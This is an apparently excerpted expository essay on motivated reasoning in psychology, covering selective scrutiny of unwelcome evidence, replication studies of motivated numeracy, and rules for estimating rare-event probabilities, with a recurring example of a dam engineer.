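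### Why people also study the other side

If people mainly avoided unwelcome information, they should remember less of it. A 1999 meta-analysis by Alice Eagly and colleagues examined whether people remember information better when it agrees with their attitudes. *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?*, a later summary of their work, reports that researchers had found this effect only inconsistently. In the group's own experiments, people remembered messages they disagreed with as well as those they agreed with. This held for messages about abortion and about gay people serving in the military, on tests given soon after the message and two weeks later, and among both activists and other people.

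The explanation in *Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* is that people can defend an attitude without avoiding the evidence against it. They often examine that evidence carefully and remember it fairly well, because they have to know an argument to answer it. The engineer may learn the most alarming report almost by heart because she expects the review panel to ask about it.

People's reading choices fit this explanation. In a 1969 experiment by Lowin, people chose more opposing information when it looked easy to refute. An argument from a novice is less threatening than one from an expert, and defeating it may even be reassuring. Canon found in 1964 that people who expected to debate an issue became more interested in opposing material, while those who expected to write an essay defending their view preferred supporting material.

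Hart and colleagues treat the debate result as a sign of accuracy motivation, since knowing the other side's arguments is useful for planning a rebuttal. But a debater who reads those arguments to plan a rebuttal is trying to win, which is a directional goal. The finding that people seek out opposing information when it helps them with a current task is therefore weaker evidence for a desire for accuracy than it first appears.

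Even people who dislike uncertainty do not always overlook what contradicts them. *The closed-mindedness that wasn't* describes an experiment on people with a high need for structure, who might be expected to settle on an impression early and ignore the exceptions. They better remembered whichever kind of behaviour was rarer, perhaps because it stood out. When most of another person's behaviour matched their expectations, they recalled 50 percent of the behaviours that did not match and 42 percent of those that did. When most of it contradicted their expectations, they recalled 48 percent of the matching behaviours and 33 percent of the others. The statistical evidence that this pattern depended on need for structure was borderline.

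People can therefore remember unwelcome evidence well without having reasoned fairly about it. If the engineer can recite every warning in the file, she may have read them to find out whether the dam is dangerous or to prepare her replies. The difference between the two is how she treated the warnings after reading them.

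## Checking unwelcome evidence harder

In selective scrutiny, people accept welcome evidence after a quick look but examine unwelcome evidence until they find a flaw. In 1991 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this difference using two questions. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) explain in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that people implicitly ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't.

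The answer to the first question is almost always yes, because some evidence exists for all but the wildest claims. The answer to the second is usually no, because almost every study has some weakness in its data collection or analysis. An engineer who asks the first question about reassuring reports and the second about alarming ones can read a great deal without changing her opinion of the dam. She may even defend treating the reports differently as good method. Gilovich and his colleagues found that when people chose the standard of proof for settling a factual question, those who wanted to accept the claim favoured a version of the lenient standard, and those who wanted to reject it favoured a version of the strict one.

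People often reason better when they ask the strict question. Dawson and colleagues showed this with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that most people fail. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. People must pick the cards that test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. About 20 percent of people get this right. Many choose the 4, which can't break the rule, and ignore the 7. Paying people for the right answer helps little.

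In the first of two experiments, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire that sorted them into people with strong, changeable emotions and people with calmer ones. They then read that scientists were testing whether everyone of one type in a sample of monks and rabbis had died early. Each of four cards represented one of these men. Two cards showed the man's emotional type, two showed whether he had died early or late, and the students had to choose two to turn over. When the hypothesis concerned the other type, 10 percent of the students chose correctly, compared with 46 percent when it concerned their own. Most students in both groups picked the card showing the type in question. Those who felt threatened were more likely to also pick the card for a man who had died late, which would refute the hypothesis if he turned out to be of their type.

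### How sound rejections add up to a biased total

A strict check is good practice, so the bias must come from applying it to only some of the evidence. Suppose the engineer has ten independent studies of whether her dam design is safe on this kind of rock. Five suggest that it is safe and five that it is unsafe, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 for its side. If she starts at even odds, the reassuring studies multiply the odds of safety by 2⁵, or 32, and the alarming ones divide them by 32, so the odds stay even.

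Now suppose that she rechecks only the five alarming studies and finds real flaws in two of them. One team tested the wrong kind of rock, and another counted the same failure twice. She discards both studies, as she should. The odds of safety become

2⁵ / 2³ = 32/8 = 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

A colleague who hoped to find a danger might recheck only the reassuring studies, discard two for equally good reasons, and arrive at 20 percent. The two would then be 60 percentage points apart after reading the same ten studies, although neither had made an unfair criticism. If the engineer had discarded one study instead of two, she would be at 67 percent, and if she had discarded three, she would be at 89 percent.

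A reviewer who audits her rejections will find nothing wrong with them. The error is in how she treats the five studies she never reopened. If two in five alarming studies had serious flaws, about two in five reassuring ones probably do too, and she should trust an unchecked study less than one that has passed a check. Say that a sound study points the right way two times in three, which gives the likelihood ratio of 2, and that a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. An unchecked study then points the right way with a probability of

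0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6

and the wrong way with a probability of 0.4, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. Five unchecked reassuring studies multiply the odds by about 7.6, the three surviving alarming ones divide them by 8, and the chance that the dam is safe comes out at 49 percent. She can make this correction without reopening a single reassuring study, provided she remembers that she hasn't checked them.

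### Judging research on the death penalty

In the best-known experiment on selective scrutiny, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) used two invented studies of capital punishment. Their paper, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, argues that people with strong opinions tend to accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against.

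Each student read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other followed murder rates over time. The experimenters varied which method went with which conclusion, so neither conclusion always had the better method. For each study, students first saw a card with only the result and reported how it had changed their views. They then read about the method, critics' objections and the researchers' replies, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

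In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014. The table shows the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study.

| Readers | 1979: study finding deterrence | 1979: study finding none | 2014: study finding deterrence | 2014: study finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the death penalty | 1.5 | −1.6 | 4.02 | 0.78 |
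| Opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 | −0.56 | 2.25 |

In both years, each side rated the study it agreed with as better, by 1.8 to 3.2 points. Ratings of how convincing each study was showed the same pattern. The 1979 opponents thought poorly of both studies, but they were much harsher about the one they disagreed with.

Kunda points out that the students raised respectable objections about small samples, non-random samples and missing controls for other variables, but whether they raised them depended on the study's conclusion. The experimenters had supplied criticisms, so the students didn't have to find the problems themselves. The experiment therefore shows that people make more use of objections to unwelcome research, but it doesn't show whether they go looking for them.

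The 1979 experiment also became famous because the same mixed evidence seemed to drive the two sides apart. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further towards it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. This polarisation has held up less well than the biased ratings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported their own change of attitude. But Guess and Coppock write that no replication has found polarisation by comparing attitudes measured before and after. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao concluded that mixed evidence sometimes makes moderate opinions extreme, but not often. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even real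 polarisation is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

Guess and Coppock trace the problem to the original design, which gave everyone the same mixed evidence and had no control group. In their larger experiment, they randomly varied how many studies people read on each side, and people's views moved towards the evidence whichever side they had started on. Among people with extreme initial attitudes, each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. So someone can dismiss an unwelcome study as badly done and still be influenced by it a little. If the engineer is like these readers, an alarming report influences her more than her complaints about it suggest.

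Kunda also inferred that people believe unwelcome evidence if they have no means of refuting it. She based this on the cards in the 1979 study that gave only a result, after which both groups reported moving towards whichever result they had just read. The welcome result still moved them about twice as far as the unwelcome one. In the 2014 replication, the unwelcome result alone barely changed anyone's reported attitude to the death penalty, and the small shifts were away from that result. The biased ratings are therefore firmer evidence than the early shifts behind Kunda's inference.

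### Threatening news about health

The Stanford students were defending opinions, and probably few of them had much to gain or lose from the truth about deterrence. In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, the evidence threatened some readers personally. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of serious health problems. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little.

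Heavy coffee drinkers might have doubted the article because they already knew of reasons to think coffee harmless. Kunda therefore looked at men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but were not at risk. Among them, heavy and light consumers found the article equally convincing. She also tried a version that described the health problems as mild, and the difference between heavy and light consumers among the women disappeared. Readers were more doubtful than others only when they would suffer seriously if the article were true.

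Molden and Higgins describe a later experiment by Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken (1992) that reproduced the main result. People read reports of either a strong or a weak link between caffeine and disease. The women with the most to fear were the least convinced. They also tried hardest to find flaws in the research, and found the most. This helps answer the question the 1979 experiment left open, because these readers looked for weaknesses themselves.

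Sherman and Kunda (1989) had people read a detailed account of a study on caffeine and a serious disease. Some read that caffeine helped the disease to progress, which was bad news for heavy consumers, and others read that caffeine slowed it, which was bad news for light consumers. In both cases, the threatened readers were less persuaded. They listed fewer strengths when asked for the strengths of the study's method, and they gave lower ratings to particular features, including the sample size, the use of self-reported behaviour and the prestige of the research institution.

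Yet threatened readers could tell the study's strong features from its weak ones, though they rated the strong ones lower than other readers did. An engineer who reasoned this way would give an alarming report by a leading laboratory more weight than one by an unknown consultant, but would give both less weight than a colleague with no bonus would.

In these caffeine experiments, the threat depended on readers' existing habits. Pyszczynski, Greenberg and Kathleen Holt (1985) instead created the threat by telling people that they had done well or badly on a test of social sensitivity. Everyone then read two studies, one concluding that the test was valid and one that it wasn't. Compared with people told they had done badly, those told they had done well found the study supporting the test more convincing and better conducted, and the opposing study less so. Even here, unmotivated reasoning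 could produce the same judgments, since people with good reason to think themselves socially sensitive also have reason to doubt a test that scores them low.

### More checking or a different kind of checking

These judgments could differ because people think longer about unwelcome evidence or because they think about it differently. Peter Ditto and David Lopez measured the amount of checking in experiments published in 1992. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of the best known one. The experimenters told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. People put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. The experimenters told some of them that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they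 did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. People hoping for a change waited longer before accepting the result than people hoping against one.

In another experiment from the same paper, people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information on cards that they turned over one at a time. Those who disliked the student turned over a few cards and "called it a day", as Gilbert puts it in a passage quoted by Decision Science News. Those who liked him kept going in the hope of finding something good. The same uneven stopping can bias an engineer's search through her files, but here people knew what the evidence suggested and were deciding whether it was enough.

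Ditto and other colleagues used an invented enzyme again in 1998. They told all the participants that they had tested positive for it, but told half that the enzyme was good for their health and half that it was bad. They also said the test gave a false positive for either 10 percent or 0.05 percent of people without the enzyme. If the test detects every real case, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10 in the first version and 2,000 in the second. People who thought the enzyme was good for them judged the test highly valid in both versions, ignoring a 200-fold difference in the strength of the evidence. People who thought it was bad for them did notice the error rate, largely dismissing the less reliable test and judging the more reliable one somewhat more valid.

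Ditto explains such results by how much people think. They think little about good news and harder about bad news, and hard thinking turns up problems. Molden and Higgins report that people facing unfavourable results spent more time on them and came up with more alternative explanations. When another task kept them from making this extra effort, their judgments became much less critical. This last result is good evidence for Ditto's view, because distraction should have made little difference if people simply gave unwelcome evidence a low mark as soon as they saw it.

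Kunda held, as in her disagreement with Kruglanski, that motives can change how people think as well as how long they think. If the engineer's bonus affected only how long she looked, then giving her plenty of time and requiring her to spend an hour on every report should make her judge reassuring and alarming reports alike. If the bonus also affects what she looks for, she will spend the hour looking for faults in an alarming report but for strengths in a reassuring one.

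Some research on persuasion seems to favour the first prediction. In a typical experiment, students read arguments for a policy they disliked, such as higher tuition fees. Those who believed the policy would affect them thought harder about the arguments than those who did not. They were less persuaded by weak arguments, as one would expect, but *more* persuaded by strong ones. Many researchers concluded that having a lot at stake makes people think more deeply and no less fairly. Kunda objected that the experiments did not compare students who opposed higher fees with students who wanted them. The opponents may have recognised a strong argument for higher fees and still thought it weaker than supporters would have.

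A 1986 experiment by Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto came closer to making that comparison. People read arguments for and against raising the drinking age to 21. Those who cared most about the issue had more thoughts about the arguments on both sides, but a larger share of their thoughts about the opposing arguments was critical. They also started with more extreme opinions, so their involvement may not have caused the difference.

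The responses of Sherman and Kunda's threatened readers are also hard to explain by the amount of thinking alone. Reading a study longer but impartially should reveal more strengths as well as more weaknesses, yet these readers listed fewer strengths than the others. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and tried more extensively to refute them. The evidence fits a combination of the two views, in which people put extra effort into unwelcome evidence and spend much of it looking for faults. If so, a tight deadline might make the engineer less hard on the alarming reports, but only because she would read them as superficially as the reassuring ones.

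### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared an obvious remedy for bias, telling people to be fair, with asking them to consider the opposite result. The first of its two experiments returned to biased judgments of evidence on social issues. Some people were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if exactly the same study had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be objective had no effect, while the question about the opposite result removed the bias. The second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, and considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair.

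The failure of the appeal suggests that people were not slanting their ratings on purpose, since someone who knows she is being unfair can stop when asked. Under the illusion of objectivity, people think they are already complying. The success of the other instruction shows that people had the skills they needed. They could see what was wrong with a study they liked once they imagined disliking its result, so the bias had come from not using a standard they already had.

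The 1984 result fits the amount view, because imagining the opposite result gives people a reason to check welcome evidence as hard as unwelcome evidence. It also fits Kunda's view, because the question brings different objections to mind. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a motive keeps pushing people towards the answer they want whatever question they ask themselves, because some bias should then have remained. On this point, the result favours the minimal version of Kunda's theory, in which a wish influences reasoning by determining the question people ask.

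Considering the opposite also helps people who have no stake in the conclusion. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts in a realistic setting were less prone to anchoring when they listed arguments against the starting figure. The technique's success therefore can't show that an error was motivated, because it also reduces errors that come from what happens to be on a person's mind.

The engineer could apply it to her gauges by asking, before she writes down a normal pressure reading, whether she would have accepted a high reading from a gauge of the same age without checking when it was last calibrated. But she has to answer that question herself, and she has a bonus at stake, which the people in the 1984 experiments did not. If she persuades herself that she would have accepted the high reading too, asking the question won't help. She would do better to decide which gauges to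 trust before she reads them.

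## Choosing the rule that gives the desired answer

Even if the engineer decides in advance which gauges to trust, she needs a method for turning their readings into a probability. Many problems have more than one respectable method, and these can give very different answers from the same facts. Her bonus could therefore bias her estimate through her choice of method, without affecting what she remembers, what she reads or how hard she checks it.

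### The cab problem

A puzzle that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1972 shows how much the answers from two methods can differ. A taxi causes an accident at night and drives off. In this city, 15 percent of the taxis are green and the rest are blue. A witness says the taxi was green, and tests in similar light show that the witness names the right colour 80 percent of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was green?

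Someone who relies on the witness alone will answer 80 percent. The other method starts from the base rate, here the share of green taxis. Out of every 100 taxis, 15 are green, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them green. The witness would also mistake 17 of the 85 blue taxis for green ones. Only 12 of the 29 taxis called green are green, so the answer is 41 percent. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same result: multiplying the prior odds of 15 to 85 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 60 to 85, or 41 percent.

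Textbooks usually treat 41 percent as correct, but there is a case for a higher figure. The 15 percent is green taxis' share of all taxis, while the calculation needs their share of the taxis that cause accidents and drive off. If each green taxi were three times as likely as a blue one to do this, the answer would be 68 percent. Someone who thought the fleet sizes were irrelevant might start from even odds, which gives 80 percent. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank consider it controversial at best to claim that such problems have a single right answer, because rival schools of statistics have always answered them differently.

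A lawyer for the green company could insist on using the base rate, while a lawyer for the blue company could call it irrelevant. They would agree on every fact in the case, but their probability estimates would differ by 39 percentage points.

### Thinking like the company's lawyer

People switch between statistical and other ways of reasoning for reasons unrelated to what they want. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argued in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people are more likely to use rough versions of statistical principles when they can clearly see that chance is involved, or when reasoning statistically about the subject is the norm in their culture.

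Kunda, one of the paper's four authors, later cited two experiments that directly examined whether a directional goal also affects which rule people use. In the first, Ginossar and Trope (1987) gave participants the cab problem, in which people typically ignore the base rate. But when the experimenters asked participants to answer as if they were the green company's lawyer, they used the base rate and gave much lower estimates when green taxis were rare.

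The second experiment, by Sanitioso and Kunda (1991), concerned the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one. Subjects decided how many sports competitions they would want to watch before predicting the athletes' end-of-season ranking. Some expected watching each competition to take a lot of effort, and others expected it to take little. They then judged how well a single competition, or several combined, would predict the athletes' final scores. Only those who expected a lot of effort thought several competitions were a better guide than one.

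The people who wanted to avoid work were the ones who saw the value of more evidence. Kunda explains that they wanted to conclude that a small sample would be enough. If predictions improve quickly with each competition, a person might be able to stop after four, but if they improve slowly, she might have to watch twenty. Believing that samples become reliable quickly gave them a reason to stop early.

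Kunda cautioned that both results could have arisen without bias. The motivated subjects might have thought harder and found a better rule that happened to suit them. The cab experiment could not rule this out, because it did not show whether people playing the lawyer would also have used a base rate that hurt their client.

If 85 percent of the taxis were green, the base rate would raise the probability that the guilty taxi was green to 96 percent, so the lawyer would do better to rely on the witness alone and say 80 percent. People who simply thought harder and people who picked the convenient rule would both answer 41 percent when green taxis were rare. When green taxis were common, those who thought harder would answer 96 percent and those who picked the convenient rule would answer 80 percent.

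Kunda asked for a test of this kind, in which people with the same goal use a rule when it is likely to help them but not when it is likely to hurt them. Alternatively, she suggested showing that people with opposite goals use different rules of equal complexity.

Another weakness of the cab experiment is that subjects playing a lawyer may have given the figure a lawyer would defend in court without believing it themselves. The sports experiment avoids this problem because its subjects had their own reason to want a small sample.

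### Reading a table about gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment that comes close to Kunda's test. They showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what it had found. For some people the study was about whether a new cream helped skin rashes. For others it was about whether crime rose or fell in cities that banned people from carrying concealed handguns. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers from one version:

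| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The correct method is to compare the proportions of cities where crime rose. Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with a ban, or 75 percent, and in 107 of 128 cities without one, or 84 percent, so cities with a ban did better. Two shortcuts wrongly suggest that bans lead to more crime. Some people look only at the cities with a ban and notice that crime rose in far more of them than it fell. Others look only at the cities where crime rose and notice that most of them had a ban.

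For other subjects, the experimenters swapped the column headings but not the numbers, so that the shortcuts favoured bans and the proportions counted against them. Each person saw only one table, chosen at random. A liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican might therefore have a political reason either to look past the shortcuts or to accept them. If a motive only makes people think harder, they should do equally well with both tables, but if it affects which method they use, they should compare proportions more often when the shortcuts give an answer they dislike.

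Fifty-nine percent of subjects got the problem wrong. The researchers also tested subjects' numeracy, their ability and willingness to reason with numbers. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth were right. In the gun version, only 57 percent of that tenth were right, and people did better when the right answer suited their politics. The researchers' statistical model put this advantage at 45 percentage points for people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly and 25 points for people who had answered three.

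These results support two claims. The first, the one that bears on Kunda's test, is that people are more likely to interpret a table correctly when the correct answer is the one they want. The second, known as motivated numeracy, is that this bias is stronger in people who are good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues had expected both, because they thought people use whatever reasoning skills they have to defend the views of their groups. The evidence for the second claim was less precise from the start, since the difference between the two advantages was 20 points with a margin of error of 16.

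### What the replications found

Later experiments have produced different results for the two claims. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) counted one independent team that had reproduced motivated numeracy in Australia, six papers that had failed to reproduce it, and three with mixed results. They classed *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, as mixed, but *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, which questions how numeracy could produce such an effect, lists it among the papers that did not find the effect.

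Members of the original team had suggested that small or unrepresentative samples might have caused the failures. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it would be representative enough. They used the original numbers in tables about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

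People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. The difference was still 8.1 points after the researchers accounted for what people already believed about the policy. But numeracy helped people by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the advantage of a welcome answer was actually larger among people with below-average numeracy (19 points) than among the rest (2 points), although this difference could have been due to chance.

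An earlier experiment on immigration policy also supported only the first claim. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, studied 746 western Europeans and reported that people's outlooks influenced how they read the data, but that the highly numerate were no more polarised than anyone else. Even the first claim does not hold for every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports a study in which 1,114 people read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other aspects of the pandemic. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on each topic.

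Yu and Opfer's study of 1,000 Americans complicates the second claim. They found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their earlier opinion about the effect of gun control on crime, but not when they sorted them by political identity. People's expectations may therefore matter here as well as their loyalties.

The same study suggests that many of the mistakes come from difficulty with proportions and have little to do with politics. Yu and Opfer also presented the data as two lines of equal length, one for cities with a ban and one for cities without. They coloured each line to show the proportion of cities where crime had risen, so that readers could compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75 percent higher with the lines than with the tables, whether the data supported people's politics, contradicted them or had nothing to do with them.

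These experiments give reasonable support to the claim that people do better when they like the correct answer, at least on some political topics, and little support to the claim that numerate people are more biased. But even a reliable difference of 9 points does not prove that people choose their method to suit their politics. If 9 percent of people ignored the table and gave their party's answer, they would all be right when that answer was correct and all wrong when it wasn't. This would produce a 9-point difference even if everyone else reasoned without bias. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to see people's calculations as well as their answers.

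The gun tables also differ from the engineer's situation because only one method was correct, so a colleague could point out that using a shortcut was a mistake. The engineer's choice between two respectable methods would be harder to criticise.

### When there are few events to count

Suppose ten dams of the engineer's design exist and none has failed. The simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, but she can hardly tell her client that the dam cannot fail. She needs a rule for estimating the probability of something that has not happened yet, and statisticians offer several.

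The best known is due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that, before anyone has seen the record, every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally probable. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that ten dams in a row survive is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Weighting each possible rate by this chance and taking the average gives

∫*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)¹⁰ d*p* = (1/132) / (1/11) = 1/12, or 8.3 percent,

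where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For *s* failures in *n* trials, the general formula is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The effect is the same as adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record.

The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to very low and very high rates. It is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success, so the formula is (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1) and the estimate for the dams is 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent. One can argue for Laplace's rule because it favours no failure rate over any other, or for the Jeffreys prior because, unlike Laplace's assumption of equal probability, it gives consistent results whether one works in probabilities or in odds.

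| Record | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 10 trials | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 0 failures in 1,000 trials | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 1 failure in 10 trials | 16.7% | 13.6% |
| 100 failures in 1,000 trials | 10.1% | 10.0% |

After 100 failures in 1,000 trials, Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior give almost the same estimate. With no failures, Laplace's estimate is about twice as high, however long the record gets. An engineer who wants a low figure can therefore roughly halve her estimate by choosing the Jeffreys prior, and she can defend that choice with reasons many statisticians would accept.

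She also has to decide what counts as a trial, which can matter more than either rule. Her client wants to know the chance that the dam will fail in its first ten years. If she counts the first decade of each of the ten existing dams, she has 10 trials. But if those dams are all forty years old, she could count every decade that each has survived, which gives her 40. Or she could count all dams of a similar size, whatever their design. Suppose there are 500 of these and 4 failed in their first decade.

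| What counts as a trial | Record | Laplace's rule | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first decade of each dam of this design | 0 in 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| Every decade of each dam of this design | 0 in 40 | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| The first decade of each dam of similar size | 4 in 500 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Switching rules changes the estimate by a factor of two at most, but under Laplace's rule, she can divide it by eight if she decides that other experience is relevant, such as the later decades of old dams or the records of dams with other designs. Splitting the same record into smaller pieces makes little difference. If she counted 400 years instead of 40 decades, Laplace's rule would still put the chance of failure over ten years at 2.4 percent.

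Someone could object to each choice in the table. A dam's fourth decade may reveal little about its first if weak dams tend to fail early, and most of the 500 dams of similar size may stand on different rock. The engineer can raise whichever objections rule out the figures she dislikes. A colleague who hoped to find a danger could raise the others and settle on 8.3 percent. People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI face the same choices, but they have no past catastrophes to count and no obvious unit to treat as a trial.

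These figures show how much freedom the engineer has, though people may use only part of it. Even if she uses all of it, she can get no lower than 0.9 percent, the lowest figure in the table. To believe a figure of 0.5 percent, she would need another reason to think her dam is safer than the others.

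## Why people cannot believe whatever they like

According to Kunda, the engineer can lower her estimate from 0.9 percent to 0.5 percent only if she has a reason that she thinks a dispassionate observer would accept. If wishes acted on beliefs directly, she could believe 0.5 percent without such a reason.

### How a justification succeeds or fails

The engineer's argument depends on what she knows or can look up. Suppose she remembers that her dam has a newer kind of drain beneath it than the dams in the records. If she has also read that such drains halve the rate of failure, she can lower her estimate from 0.9 to 0.45 percent. If she knows only that the drains are new, she can begin to argue for a lower estimate but has no way to work out a number.

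The engineer's argument also has to be one she thinks a sensible stranger would accept. She can assume that new drains help, because most engineers would agree, but not that they make failure impossible. Kunda saw the same limit in her caffeine experiment with Sherman, where readers threatened by the study still recognised its strong features. A real stranger might be stricter than the one she imagines, and ask whether new drains clog.

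When the argument for a yes-or-no conclusion fails, a person can simply give the conclusion up. When the conclusion is a number, she can instead choose the value closest to the one she wants that she can still justify. An engineer who can't justify an estimate of 0.5 percent may well settle on 0.9 percent, even though a fair reading of her files would give 2 percent.

Sports fans behave much as this account predicts. In a 1983 study by Gilovich, fans whose team had lost became more confident that it would win a rematch when he reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game. If there had been no fluke, they lost faith in the team's talent. They could keep believing in their team only if they had an excuse for the defeat. A fluke makes the result a worse guide to both teams, so the reminder should also have made the winning team's fans less confident, but it hardly affected them.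 Kunda cautions that the two groups may have had different opinions of the teams before the game, which could also explain the difference.

### How far wishes move beliefs

Much of the evidence that wishes have limited effects on belief comes from experiments in which people freely agree to defend something they don't believe. Afterwards they have reason to feel foolish or dishonest, and they could remove that discomfort completely by coming to agree with what they said. They seldom go that far. In a 1967 experiment by Linder, Cooper and Jones, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech then opposed it less than a control group did, but they still opposed it. Greenbaum and Zemach found the same in 1972 among people who had endorsed police brutality on a university campus.

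In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, people described a dull task as "very enjoyable" and "a lot of fun". On a scale from −5 to 5, the starting attitude to the task was −0.45, and those who had praised it rated it 1.35. A rating that matched their words would have been close to 5, so their attitudes moved about a third of the way. The ratings did go from negative to positive, which shows that people can change sides if they start out nearly neutral.

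People's opinions of themselves can shift even less. Dunning, Story and Tan (1989) gave people a training session that praised either social skills or task skills as the key to success in business. People then rated themselves higher on the skills they had heard praised and lower on the others, but the largest average change was 4.3 points on a 100-point percentile scale.

In these experiments, people's existing beliefs set the limit. Klein and Kunda (1989) found a similar limit when people were given new facts. They told participants to expect a history trivia game with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent. Everyone saw him get a perfect score on some sample questions. Those expecting a partner, who presumably wanted him to be good, judged him better at history than those expecting an opponent did. But even those expecting an opponent judged him better than average.

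The future opponents also thought that the average student was better at the game and that luck mattered more, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. In terms of Bayes' rule, they lowered the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 20 percent of players are experts, and that 60 percent of experts and 10 percent of non-experts would get a perfect score. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and a perfect score raises the chance that the man is an expert from 20 to 60 percent. If his opponent decides that the questions were easy and that 30 percent of non-experts would get a perfect score, the ratio falls to 2 and the chance to 33 percent.

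Further excuses can bring the ratio closer to 1, and a ratio of 1 would leave the estimate at 20 percent. To go lower based on the score alone, the opponent would have to believe that ordinary players are more likely than experts to answer everything correctly, which no dispassionate observer would accept. So in this example, the opponent's wish can cancel the effect of the evidence but can't reverse it.

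In the minimal version of Kunda's theory, the motive causes the bias, but only the available beliefs and rules determine its size. If that is right, a bonus of $100,000 should bias the engineer no more than a bonus of $1,000, provided that each is large enough to make her ask whether the dam is safe.

This changes if the motive also keeps the engineer searching. If she stops as soon as the evidence favors the answer she wants, she will get that answer more often when she is willing to search for longer, and a larger bonus could make her willing. Hutmacher and colleagues also give the motive a larger role than the minimal version does. They consider it reasonable to treat a belief's importance to a person's identity as the main guide to how much motivated reasoning to expect, though they want more research on whether this covers every case. Their view is compatible with the minimal version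 if a strong motive makes people use more of the freedom that the evidence leaves them.

### Compromise and anchoring

Small shifts in attitude don't prove that people were looking for a justification, because, as Kunda admits, they might instead reflect a compromise between two wishes. Someone who has endorsed a law against free speech, for example, may want both to agree with her own statement and to keep her old opinion. Her final attitude would depend on which wish was stronger, and she wouldn't need any reasons for it. Kunda adds that people might still use a biased memory search to arrive at the compromise.

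Anchoring is another possible explanation, since people's own extreme statements might act as an anchor and pull their attitudes partway toward it. But when experimenters gave people little choice about making the same statements, their attitudes did not change, although the anchor was just as extreme. A defender could say that anchoring happens only when people have a motive, but then it is unclear how this explanation differs from Kunda's. Anchoring may itself involve a selective search for reasons, which would fit the finding by Mussweiler and his colleagues that listing arguments against an anchor weakens its effect.

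The compromise explanation is harder to rule out with these experiments. To test it, researchers would have to keep people's wishes the same and vary how open the evidence is to interpretation. A compromise between two wishes should not change, whereas a bias that depends on finding a justification should grow when justifications are easier to find.

### Vague terms and elastic facts

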